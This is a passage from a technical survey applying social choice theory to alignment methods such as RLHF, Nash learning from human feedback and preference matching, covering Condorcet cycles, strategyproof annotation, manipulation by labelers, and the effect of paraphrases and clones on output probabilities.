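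Munos and colleagues give an example that favors this approach. It has three types of people, each of whom has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$. RLHF always outputs $y_1$ if the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and always $y_2$ if it makes up slightly more. The Nash equilibrium changes smoothly with the first type's share, and in both cases it gives each response a probability of about one third.

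The stability is an advantage over RLHF, but the lottery reflects a balance of power between majorities, and it resembles proportional representation in this example only by coincidence. If the first type shrinks to $\tfrac13 - \varepsilon$, only $y_3$ loses probability, also falling to $\tfrac13 - \varepsilon$, even though people of the first type have no opinion about $y_3$.

### How often there is a Condorcet winner

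Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely mixing is. They suppose that $m$ annotators each rank $n$ responses independently, using the *Luce model*. Response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, an annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. For a fixed $m \ge 3$ and weights that stay between two positive bounds, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls with $n$ roughly as

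$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is $m/2$ rounded up. For three annotators this is $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many responses halve the probability.

A rough argument explains the exponent. With three annotators, a Condorcet winner is a response that no other response beats in two of the three rankings. It typically has to be among the top $\sqrt n$ or so responses in every ranking, since otherwise two annotators would probably both prefer some other response. A given response ranks that high in all three with probability of about $(n^{-1/2})^3$, and there are $n$ responses, so the probability that a Condorcet winner exists scales roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. If all rankings are equally likely, this probability is about 26% for 100 responses and 2.8% for 10,000.

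The probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast in $n$. A reward can put responses in the same order as every majority only if there are no cycles, so Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models almost never capture human preferences. This is true if capturing preferences means agreeing with every majority, but the cycle may be among mediocre responses that no sensible policy would produce.

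The more serious problem is that the cycles do not come from the preferences of the whole population. In the Luce model, a random person prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards $\log \lambda_i$, and the rankings are those of the Gumbel model behind preference matching. A majority of the population therefore prefers whichever response has the larger weight, so there are no cycles, and NLHF always outputs the response with the largest weight, as Liu and colleagues prove for Bradley–Terry preferences.

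The theorem is therefore about small panels. Three annotators drawn from this population will usually have cyclic majorities over a long list of responses, and a policy trained on those majorities will mix. A much larger panel judging the same list will usually find the winner, so a policy trained on its majorities won't mix. The diversity described by the theorem is mostly sampling error. The model has no camps of people with opposed rankings, which could create cycles in the population itself.

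Because the weights are bounded, the best response is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the worst to be someone's first choice, however long the list grows. This is reasonable when all the responses are competent, but not when some are gibberish.

Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% were cyclic. This figure depends on how they generated the mixtures, so it doesn't measure how common cycles are among real people. They also cite Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard's 2001 work as evidence that cycles occur in real data. Measuring how often cycles occur among language model responses would take many judgments of the same three pairs, because single labels can form a cycle by chance. With one random label per pair, three equally good responses form a cycle a quarter of the time. Single labels from the five people formed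 one 24% of the time, although their majorities contain no cycle. Distinguishing a 55–45 majority from an even split takes about 400 judgments per pair.

### Other payoffs

Shi and colleagues rule out preference matching and also determine which payoffs $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ keep the good properties of the raw share. The conditions are cumulative, and the last two assume that $\Psi$ is continuous at one half and that there are no ties.

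| Property | Necessary and sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | $\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t > \tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |
| Also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | In addition, $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |
| Also satisfies the Smith criterion | In addition, $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |

The last condition makes the game symmetric, so one side's gain from a contest equals the other's loss. Both the raw share and the log-odds payoff $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ satisfy this condition.

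The square root, $\Psi(t) = \sqrt t$, satisfies only the first condition, and the equilibrium policy can then put all its probability on a response that loses to every other response. For example, suppose three responses form a cycle, each beating the next by two to one, and 49.1% of people rank a fourth response first while everyone else ranks it last. The fourth loses to each of the other three, yet the equilibrium policy always outputs it, because the square root penalizes uneven results and the fourth response's contests are all close.

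People are unlikely to choose a square root deliberately, but Shi and colleagues point out that a learned preference model distorts the true shares, and the distortion acts like a $\Psi$. Condorcet consistency holds even if the model is badly wrong about the size of a majority, as long as it puts each majority on the right side of one half and scores a response against itself at exactly one half.

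The Smith criterion asks for more. The model's estimates for the two orders of a pair, $\hat P(y \succ y')$ and $\hat P(y' \succ y)$, must add up to 1. Several preference models in use don't ensure this, and a network that favours whichever response it reads first will violate it. The repair is to run the model in both orders and use

$$\tfrac12\big[\hat P(y \succ y') + 1 - \hat P(y' \succ y)\big].$$

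This doubles the cost of each comparison, and it doesn't help with a 51–49 majority that the model puts on the wrong side.

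## Strategyproofness and manipulation by annotators

The methods described so far assume that annotators answer truthfully. But an annotator who cares what a model tells millions of people may answer falsely if that would move the policy closer to what they want. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they prefer by answering falsely. Applying this definition to policies, which are lotteries over responses, requires specifying when a person prefers one lottery to another, and a person's ranking of the responses determines this for only some pairs of lotteries.

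### When one lottery beats another

The usual test, *stochastic dominance*, compares the total probabilities that two lotteries give to a person's top choice, top two choices, and so on. Lottery $p$ dominates lottery $q$ if none of $p$'s totals is smaller than $q$'s and at least one is larger.

A lottery $p$ dominates a lottery $q$ when everyone with a given ranking has higher expected utility under $p$, however strongly they feel about each response. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c. A lottery with probability 2/3 on a and 1/3 on c dominates the uniform lottery over all three, because it is more likely to select a (2/3 against 1/3) and equally likely to select one of the top two (2/3 for both). Neither this lottery nor the certainty of b dominates the other, because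 someone who likes b almost as much as a would prefer b, while someone who finds b hardly better than c would prefer the lottery.

Strategyproofness for lotteries has a weak and a strong version. The weak version requires only that no lie produces a lottery that dominates the one from an honest report. The strong version requires the honest lottery to dominate or equal the lottery from any lie, so no one can gain by lying, however strongly they prefer some options to others. Random dictatorship meets the strong version because a person's report matters only if that person is drawn, and reporting their true first choice is then best.

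### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard's 1977 theorem uses the strong version of strategyproofness. It states that with three or more responses, only random dictatorships are both strategyproof and ex post efficient. Each annotator's probability of being chosen must be fixed in advance, and these probabilities must be equal if the rule is to treat all annotators alike.

The argument starts with a small lie, in which a person who ranks x directly above y swaps them. For all but one value of $k$, the swap leaves the set of the person's top $k$ responses unchanged. The lottery from the honest ranking must give each of these unchanged sets at least as much probability as the lottery from the dishonest one. Since either ranking could be the honest one, the two probabilities must be equal. A swap can therefore move probability only between x and y, and only towards the one that rises.

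Gibbard showed that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over *unilateral* rules, which each depend on one person's ranking, and *duples*, which each allow only two fixed responses to win. Most of these lotteries are not ex post efficient. A duple on x and y outputs one of the two even if everyone prefers z to both. A unilateral rule that sometimes outputs a person's second choice is inefficient when everyone has the same ranking. The only rules that are both strategyproof and ex post efficient are lotteries over rules that each output one person's first choice.

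If we drop the efficiency requirement, one strategyproof rule needs only pairwise shares. It draws two responses and one person at random, and outputs whichever of the two responses that person prefers. Each response's probability is then proportional to its Borda score. For the five people, red gets 7/15, blue gets 6/15, and green gets 2/15, even though everyone ranks green below red. The rule is unsuitable for open-ended text, because with $M$ possible responses none can get a probability above $2/M$.

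Drawing several responses at once allows few additional strategyproof rules. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules that draw a shortlist from which a later step picks the winner. If people may hold any beliefs about that later step, random dictatorship is again the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity. If everyone expects each shortlisted option to have an equal chance, the rule may also draw two people and shortlist both their favourites. Choosing evenly from that shortlist still produces a random dictatorship overall. With exactly three options and at least four people, more rules qualify.

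### When people are indifferent

Gibbard's theorem assumes strict rankings, but people often have no preference between two well-written answers. The natural extension is *random serial dictatorship*. It puts the people in a random order, and each in turn keeps only their favourites among the responses still left. This rule is strongly strategyproof and ex post efficient, but it can waste probability. Brandl and colleagues consider four people, where braces mark a tie:

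- {a, c} ≻ b ≻ d
- {b, d} ≻ a ≻ c
- a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ c
- b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d

Random serial dictatorship gives a and b 5/12 each, and c and d 1/12 each. An even lottery between a and b dominates this for all four people.

Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four people and four responses, any extension of random dictatorship that treats people alike and responses alike either outputs some lotteries that another lottery dominates for everyone, or violates even weak strategyproofness. The proof goes through thirteen profiles and ends with a person whose honest ranking is b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d. Each of the four people in that profile has a single favourite, so the rule has to act as a random dictatorship, which gives b a probability of one half and a and c a quarter each. The earlier profiles imply that if this person claims to be indifferent between b and c, the rule must give each of those two a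 probability of one half. The lie therefore leaves the probability of b unchanged and moves a's quarter to c, which the person prefers to a.

### A lie that improves a maximal lottery

Maximal lotteries, the output of idealized NLHF, fail even the weak version. Suppose that thirteen people rank three responses:

- five hold A ≻ B ≻ C
- four hold B ≻ C ≻ A
- four hold C ≻ A ≻ B

A beats B by nine votes to four, B beats C by nine to four, and C beats A by eight to five, so the margins are 5, 5 and 3 votes. In a three-way cycle like this, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A, B and C have probabilities of 5/13, 3/13 and 5/13.

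Suppose one of the first five people falsely reports B ≻ A ≻ C. A's margin over B drops from 5 to 3, and the lottery now gives A, B and C probabilities of 5/11, 3/11 and 3/11.

| Report | A | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, A ≻ B ≻ C | 38% | 62% |
| False, B ≻ A ≻ C | 45% | 73% |

Both totals rise, so the new lottery dominates the old one for the annotator who lied. Swapping A and B also changed C's probability, which cannot happen under a strategyproof rule, by Gibbard's argument.

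Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity in the same example. Suppose the person honestly ranks B ≻ A ≻ C and later decides that A is better than B. A has gained support and lost none, but its probability falls from 45% to 38%. A's larger margin over B makes C more useful in the game between policies, because C beats A. A developer who trained towards this equilibrium could collect more favourable judgments of an answer and then see the model give it less often.

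When there is a Condorcet winner, an annotator cannot lie to get a lottery that dominates the honest one for them. The honest lottery always outputs the winner, so a lottery that dominates it can contain only the winner and responses the liar ranks higher. The liar already votes for those responses over the winner and they still lose, so a lottery limited to them and the winner is not maximal if it gives them any probability. The strong version of strategyproofness still fails, because a lie can create a cycle and produce a lottery that is better for the liar under some strengths of preference and worse under others. The effect can be large. In Kim and colleagues' population, a third of the people make their favourite response almost certain.

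### Ranking red last

In the five-person example, idealized RLHF outputs red, the Borda winner. The three people who hold B ≻ R ≻ G can change this output by reporting B ≻ G ≻ R, which puts red last although they prefer it to green. The table shows how the Borda scores, and the preference matching policy fitted to the same comparisons, change as more of the three lie.

| Liars | Borda scores (R, B, G) | RLHF without a penalty | Preference matching (R, B, G) |
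|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 6, 2 | Red | 51%, 38%, 11% |
| 1 | 6, 6, 3 | Red and blue tie | 41%, 41%, 18% |
| 2 | 5, 6, 4 | Blue | 33%, 43%, 25% |
| 3 | 4, 6, 5 | Blue | 25%, 43%, 33% |

One liar produces a tie and two make blue the winner. The third gains nothing and brings green within a point of winning.

Blue is the Condorcet winner, so NLHF gives these three people what they want without their having to lie. Red's two supporters can't prevent this by lying, because they already rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends Condorcet-consistent rules as less manipulable than Borda-like averaging. Kim and colleagues' test with film rankings is consistent with this, since manipulation gained much less under NLHF than under RLHF.

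### Does preference matching inherit strategyproofness?

Random dictatorship is strategyproof. Preference matching gives the same lottery under the Gumbel model, but whether it is also strategyproof depends on what the developer asks people.

Suppose the developer asks each person for a first choice and fits the rewards so that $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to the number of people who named $y$. The matching policy then gives each response a probability equal to its share of the reported first choices. If one of the $n$ people names anything but their true favourite, they move $1/n$ of the probability from that favourite to something they like less, so naming their true favourite is always best for them.

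If the developer fits the rewards to comparisons, an annotator can benefit from lying. In the table, the first liar raises blue's probability from 38% to 41%, but also raises green's from 11% to 18%. Neither lottery dominates the other for the liar, so the lie violates the strong version of strategyproofness but not the weak one. If the liar values blue at 1 and green at 0, they benefit from the lie when they value red at less than about 0.33.

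The inherited protection is also easy to lose after training. Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely outputs even more likely, which moves the output distribution from first-choice shares toward the result of a plurality election. Suppose the first-choice shares for three one-word answers are 45% A, 40% B and 15% C, and that C's supporters prefer B to A. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, giving A 53%, B 42% and C 6%. If C's supporters all name B instead, B's probability rises to 60%, so they have the same reason to abandon C that voters in a plurality election have not to "waste" a vote on a minor candidate.

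### Strategic labelers in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want the trained policy to earn a high reward by their own standards. Each of $k$ annotators judges $n$ pairs of responses. A response is a list of $d$ features, and each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them. An annotator lies by answering as if their weights were different.

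Their first example has two labelers and two responses. Response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). The first labeler cares only about the first feature and the second labeler only about the second, so a has a total reward of 1 and b has ¾. A method that maximizes total reward picks a. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for a falls to ½. The method then picks b, and the first labeler's true reward rises from ½ to ¾.

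MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest reward that any labeler gets, doesn't prevent this. In a variant where the second labeler likes both features equally, it picks a when the labelers report honestly. The same lie makes the first labeler appear to get nothing from a, so the method switches to b.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single lying labeler can destroy nearly all the welfare that a reward-summing method would otherwise achieve. The liar claims to strongly value a feature that nobody cares about and that only the liar's preferred response has. The example is somewhat contrived, since each honest labeler's preferences have only $1/(k-1)$ of the permitted strength, so one liar at full strength can outweigh all the others together.

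The paper's main negative result is that a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. The proof for randomized policies has a gap because it treats every strategyproof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and duples. This leaves out, for example, the rule of picking a person at random and then outputting one of their top two responses at random. In the paper's test case, where the labelers have different favourites but share a second choice that is almost as good, this rule gets about half of the best welfare. The bound can still be proved by moving the shared response far down every labeler's list, below many private favourites of almost equal value, because a strategyproof rule can't favour low ranks over high ones.

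Random dictatorship reaches the bound if rewards are never negative. Each person gets their favourite with probability at least $1/k$, so total welfare is at least $1/k$ of what it would be if everyone could have their favourite at once.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, estimates each labeler's weights separately and takes the median for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. With exact weights, the policy pushes each feature as far up or down as it can, depending on the sign of the median, so each feature is in effect decided by majority vote. Labelers can't change that sign by exaggerating a weight, and reversing a weight's sign can only push the feature in the direction they oppose.

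With estimated weights, a labeler's gain from lying is at most of the order of

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $\kappa_i$ measures how well labeler $i$'s comparisons cover the possible policies. The guarantee for welfare contains a similar term multiplied by $k$. For 100 labelers and 15 features, $k\sqrt{d/n}$ falls below 1 only when each labeler judges more than 150,000 pairs.

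The paper also claims that the policy approaches the welfare optimum as the number of labelers and the number of comparisons per labeler grow. The claim depends on a lemma that the median of many people's weights approaches their average, which is true for symmetric distributions but not in general. If 60% of people mildly like a feature and 40% strongly dislike it, the median weight stays mildly positive however many people take part.

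Other designs pay annotators so that honesty is profitable, or give more weight to those who have been accurate in the past. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think paying annotators this way is often impractical.

### More rules for a smaller set of preferences

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may hold any possible ranking, and that a strategyproof rule must give none of them a reason to lie. If people's preferences have more structure, there are fewer lies to deter, so more rules may be strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* works out one such case.

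A deployed model faces questions $z$ that each offer two options, and $\alpha_z$ is the difference between their feature lists. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$. Person $n$ has weights $\theta_n$, and their welfare is what they gain compared with a model that flips a coin:

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z^\top\theta_n\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big] = \theta_n^\top\psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

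The vector $\psi$ is the model's *impact*. It contains everything about the model that affects anyone's welfare, and each person's welfare is a linear function of it.

In this setting, *voting by issues* is strategyproof. People vote on each question separately, under any rule where extra support for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it and a unanimous vote decides the question. Majority rule meets both conditions, as does answering each question as a randomly drawn person would, which amounts to a random dictatorship. Voting by issues is strategyproof because a person's welfare is a sum over questions, their report affects each term only through their vote on that question, and the honest vote is best for every term.

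This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which applies only when there are at least three options. A model that writes an answer from scratch chooses among far more than two, and the result doesn't show that a majority rule is strategyproof for that choice.

### RLHF with two options at a time

The paper shows that if annotators always choose the option they prefer, and training and deployment use the same mix of questions, ordinary RLHF has the same impact as voting by issues and is therefore strategyproof. If every annotator is also equally likely to judge each question, it has the impact of a random dictatorship. The strategyproofness result seems at first to contradict the lie about red.

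In the five-person example, the fitted rewards match each colour's total win rate, though not its win rate against each of the others. If the model is given a random pair of colours and chooses between them with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, it picks red 7/15 of the time, blue 6/15 and green 2/15. The strategyproof rule that draws a random pair and lets a random person choose between them gives the same probabilities. Annotators can gain by lying when the developer instead uses these rewards to choose among all three colours, whether by maximizing reward or by preference matching.

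Annotators can also manipulate the result when they are unsure. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers one option and honestly picks it 70% of the time. They gain by picking it every time, and the paper proves that exaggerating in this way always helps. This is only mildly dishonest, since the annotator still favours the option they prefer. If everyone did it, the result would be random dictatorship, and the data would no longer show who felt strongly.

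### When one model can replace the draw

A random dictatorship over models could store one model per person and draw one for each request. A single model can replace them if it attains the average of everyone's ideal outcomes. In terms of impact, this average is $\sum_n \lambda_n \psi_n^*$, where $\psi_n^*$ is the impact that person $n$ likes best and $\lambda_n$ is their chance of being drawn. A single set of weights can attain this average if and only if the average lies in the interior of the set of possible impacts. If it lies on the boundary, for instance because everyone agrees on every question, the model would have to answer some questions with certainty. Finite weights can get arbitrarily close to certainty but can't reach it.

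The single model reproduces everyone's welfare but may not reproduce the split of opinion on each question. Suppose 60% of people like the only feature and 40% dislike it, and the answers differ in that feature by 1 on half the questions and by 3 on the other half. A random dictatorship gives the majority's answer 60% of the time on both kinds of question. The single model gives it about 54% of the time on the first kind and 62% on the second, and these errors cancel in the welfare totals.

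### The welfare cost of random dictatorship

The paper proves that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare. This is consistent with the guarantee of $1/k$ because the two results measure welfare from different baselines.

Suppose option A is worth 10 to one person and nothing to nine others, while B is worth 1 to each of the nine and nothing to the first person. A's total is 10 and B's is 9. A random dictatorship picks A a tenth of the time, so its average total is 9.1, or 91% of the best. Flipping a coin between A and B would average 9.5. Measured as a gain over the coin flip, A scores +0.5 and random dictatorship scores −0.4.

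The loss is moderate on real data. The researchers estimated each participant's weights from their choices in four datasets, then calculated what share of the best possible gain over a coin flip would be lost under an equal-weight random dictatorship. The average majority margin is 1 if people agree on every question and 0 if they split evenly on every question.

| Dataset | Welfare loss | Average majority margin |
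|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The language model data came from 2,387 annotators, and the fitted weights correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices held out from the fitting. The trolley figure is less reliable, because the weights there predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices and did worse than always guessing 50–50 by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. Errors in individual weights look like disagreement between people, so they probably inflate the measured loss.

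Some annotators would be worse off than under a coin flip, whether the developer used random dictatorship, RLHF or the policy with the highest total welfare. The paper shows how to set a minimum for each person's welfare by giving extra weight to anyone who would fall below it. The strategyproofness results don't cover such minimums, which could reward people for overstating their losses, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

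### What annotators know and control

Lying successfully requires information that most annotators lack. The developer chooses the prompts and pairs, and an annotator usually sees neither other people's answers nor the training method. In the five-person example, blue's supporters can lie successfully about red because they know that red is their main rival.

Manipulation also requires many people to have much effect. In a population of 1,000 with the same proportions as the five people, red's Borda score exceeds blue's by 200 points, and each liar reduces that lead by one. More than 200 of blue's 600 supporters would have to lie to make blue the winner, which would take an organized campaign. In a balanced cycle, a single liar can still shift a maximal lottery in their favour, but in a population of 13,000 with the earlier proportions, they would raise the chance of A by only about 0.006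 percentage points.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often express no genuine preference, especially on the complex and value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. Strategyproofness removes the incentive to misreport a true ranking, so it means little for an annotator who has none. Answers that express no preference also make the data easier to manipulate. If half of all honest answers among the 1,000 people are coin flips, Red's expected lead halves, and a liar who answers consistently changes the gap by 1.5 points on average. About 67 liars would then be enough for a tie.

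If developers train on users' feedback, the public has more opportunity to manipulate a model than hired annotators do. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible with anonymous users. It proposes using pairs of models that differ in quality to filter and weight users' comparisons. A company that wants an assistant to recommend its products could also open many accounts. Strategyproofness does not protect against this, because it only concerns what one person gains by lying about their own ranking.

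Under random dictatorship, someone who controls 1% of the accounts can redirect at most 1% of the output, whereas under Borda a small group can change the whole output if the scores are close. But they are also guaranteed that 1%, so if their chosen answer is dangerous, the model will give it to one user in a hundred.

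## Paraphrases, clones and added options

A language model can express the same answer in many different strings, whereas each candidate appears only once on an election ballot. If a voting rule treats every string as a separate candidate, an answer may gain or lose probability just because it can be phrased in many ways.

### Strings and answers

Suppose a model can answer a question about the best pet with "dog", "cat" or "feline". Suppose also that 40% of people rank "dog" first and are evenly split on which of the other two words they rank second. The other 60% rank "dog" last, and half of them rank "cat" first while half rank "feline" first. "Dog" then has more first choices than any other string, with 40% against 30% each for "cat" and "feline", even though 60% of people choose cats over dogs.

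What the axioms require depends on whether they are applied to answers or to strings. Condorcet consistency over answers requires the model to always name the cat, but over strings it requires nothing, because "cat" and "feline" tie and so neither beats every other string. Ex post efficiency rules out a misspelt "feline" only when it is applied to strings.

Proportionality is stricter over strings than over answers. If every string gets at least $\alpha$ times its first-choice share, then so does every answer, by addition. The reverse isn't true. Suppose "cat" and "feline" are the same answer and together have 60% of first choices, some of them for "feline". A model that outputs "cat" 60% of the time and never outputs "feline" can be perfectly proportional over answers, but it has $\alpha = 0$ over strings.

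Sampling temperature also affects how often the output names the cat. The rate is 60% under random dictatorship over the three strings. It falls to 53% at a temperature of 0.5, and at a temperature of zero the model always outputs "dog".

### One extra paraphrase

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use the same three words to criticize the choice model behind RLHF, and their objection applies directly to preference matching. If the only options are "dog" and "cat", with equal rewards, preference matching outputs each half the time. If "feline" is added with the same reward, each word gets one third, so the total probability of a cat answer rises to two thirds, although nobody's preference between dogs and cats has changed.

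An answer with $n$ phrasings, each with reward $r$, gets a total probability proportional to $n e^{r}$. Having ten times as many phrasings has the same effect as a reward lead of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, which an answer normally gets only by winning 91% of comparisons.

This happens because the Gumbel model gives every string an independent draw of personal taste, so a person can love "cat" and not care much for "feline". Each new synonym therefore raises the chance that a person's favourite string is a word for cat. With real paraphrases, a person's liking for one is correlated with their liking for the other. The proof that preference matching equals random dictatorship relies on independent draws, so it fails once the list contains paraphrases.

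Xu and colleagues calculate how severe this can be for *inclusive learning*, which trains the policy so that the ratio of two responses' probabilities equals the ratio in which people choose them. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one kind of message, which has ten phrasings, and 40% prefer another kind, which has $m$. The first kind then gets a total probability of $15/(15+m)$, which is 60% for $m = 10$ but only 13% for $m = 100$. Xu and colleagues expect a bias towards long answers, since a thousand-word answer can be rephrased in far more ways than a ten-word one. The longer responses in one of the preference matching experiments fit this prediction, but they come from a single setting and may have other causes.

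Standard RLHF is less affected by synonyms at this stage, because it multiplies each string's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model outputs "dog" half the time and divides the other half among synonyms for "cat", then with equal rewards the synonyms still total one half, however many there are. Preference matching removes the reference model's influence, and so removes this protection.

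### Rules that exact clones don't affect

Red and green are clones in the five-person example, since all five people rank them next to each other. Removing green shows which rules are clone-consistent:

| | Blue without green | Blue with green |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 60% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 100% |
| RLHF without a penalty | 100% | 0% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 38% |

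Random dictatorship passes because adding or deleting clones doesn't change which people have a favourite in the group. If a person's favourite is one of several clones and we delete it, the next clone moves into first place. If their favourite is something else, it stays first, because any clones we add or delete are lower in their ranking.

For maximal lotteries, let $p$ be a maximal lottery when only one of the clones, $b$, is on the list, and let $q$ be a maximal lottery among the clones alone. Divide $b$'s probability among the clones according to $q$. The combined lottery does as well as $p$ against any response outside the group, because all the clones have the same margins there. Against a clone $c$, its expected margin is

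$$\sum_{a \neq b} p_a M(a, b) + p_b \sum_{b'} q_{b'} M(b', c).$$

The first sum equals $M(p, b)$, since $b$ ties with itself, and the second equals $M(q, c)$. Neither is negative, so the combined lottery is maximal and the group's total is still $p_b$.

This argument also establishes composition consistency, which random dictatorship lacks. Suppose half of all people rank "dog" first, and two thirds of these prefer "feline" to "cat". The other half rank "cat" first, then "feline", then "dog". Overall, two thirds of people prefer "cat" to "feline", so composition consistency requires the half that doesn't go to "dog" to be split in that ratio, with 1/3 for "cat" and 1/6 for "feline". Random dictatorship gives "cat" the whole half, because it uses only first choices and so disregards which word for a cat the dog lovers prefer. This seems a minor fault, and arguably isn't one.

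*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that, under mild conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency. No deterministic rule satisfies both. Weakening composition consistency to clone consistency also admits random dictatorship, but adding Condorcet consistency again leaves only maximal lotteries.

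If people in the original dog-and-cat example are evenly split on every pair, every lottery is maximal, both before and after "feline" is added. The theory then permits a total probability of one half for the cat but doesn't require it. No method based on pairwise shares can guarantee that total without favouring some string, because three even splits don't show which two strings are the paraphrases. A developer has to look at the rankings or the text to identify them.

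### Near-duplicates

With many people, somebody will almost always rank a third option between two similar ones, so the two are not perfect clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found no perfect clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates. Perfect clones are more common in small groups. In 2,581 groups of five, each person ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions. At least one pair of perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of these groups, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. Some of the difference arises because many groups nearly agreed on the whole ranking.

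Delemazure calls two options $\alpha$-deletion clones if at most a share $\alpha$ of people separate them, and gives an example in which even a tiny $\alpha$ matters. Take 1,001 people:

- 500 hold "feline" ≻ "cat" ≻ "dog"
- 500 hold "dog" ≻ "cat" ≻ "feline"
- one holds "feline" ≻ "dog" ≻ "cat"

Only one person ranks "dog" between "cat" and "feline". If the only options are "cat" and "dog", "dog" wins by 501 to 500 and the maximal lottery always outputs it. If "feline" is added, it beats each of the others by 501 to 500, so the maximal lottery always outputs "feline". Adding a near-duplicate of "cat" therefore raises the probability of an answer meaning "cat" from 0 to 1. Delemazure uses the same rankings to prove that no deterministic rule that follows the majority between two options can be fully independent of approximate clones.

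Halpern and colleagues likewise note that a near-duplicate can change the maximal lottery no matter how closely it matches the original. But the answers' totals jump like this only near a tie. If the maximal lottery is unique before the near-duplicate is added, adding one that is close enough moves the totals only slightly, because small changes to a game's payoffs can't create equilibria far from the old ones. The required closeness depends on how narrow the majorities are, so no fixed degree of similarity is safe for every population.

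Random dictatorship is much steadier. Adding the near-duplicate can change which answer a person's first choice expresses only if that person separates the pair, so no answer's total moves by more than $\alpha$. In the example, "dog" drops from 501/1001 to 500/1001. Random dictatorship already satisfies the kind of bound that Delemazure suggests as a goal for future work on randomized rules.

Bradley–Terry rewards are the least robust, because even an exact clone can change which response has the highest reward. Among the thirteen people whose majorities form a cycle, the Borda scores are 14 for A, 13 for B and 12 for C, so idealized RLHF outputs A. Suppose a copy of C is added and people split 7–6 between C and the copy. B beats each version of C by nine to four, so it gets nine more points. The scores are now 19 for A, 22 for B, and 19 and 18 for the two versions of C, so RLHF outputs B.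 If the copy has a typo and all thirteen people prefer the original, the original scores 25 and RLHF outputs C. In all three cases, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/13, B 3/13 and C, including any copy, 5/13.

Real rankings show the same difference in robustness between rules. In the groups of five, Delemazure looked at pairs that exactly one person separated. Removing one member of the pair left the result essentially unchanged for 71% of pairs under Borda, and for 83% under ranked pairs, a Condorcet-consistent rule that perfect clones don't affect. (The paper's caption describes these numbers as failure rates, but ranked pairs scores 1 on perfect clones, where it provably never fails.)

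### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, repair the reward model by using information that comparisons lack, namely how similar the texts are. They represent each response as a point in space, typically with a language model's *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A response's weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The new loss is

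$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a small penalty on large scores.

In one of their illustrations, the space is a square and the candidates sit at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth candidate very close to the third corner takes over most of that corner's weight. The two together have 0.42, and the others fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. People also judge the new candidate almost as they judge its neighbour, so the loss and the rewards that minimize it barely change. The rewards now rank responses by a Borda score that counts each opponent according to its weight. If C and its equally good copy share C's old weight, A ranks first again.

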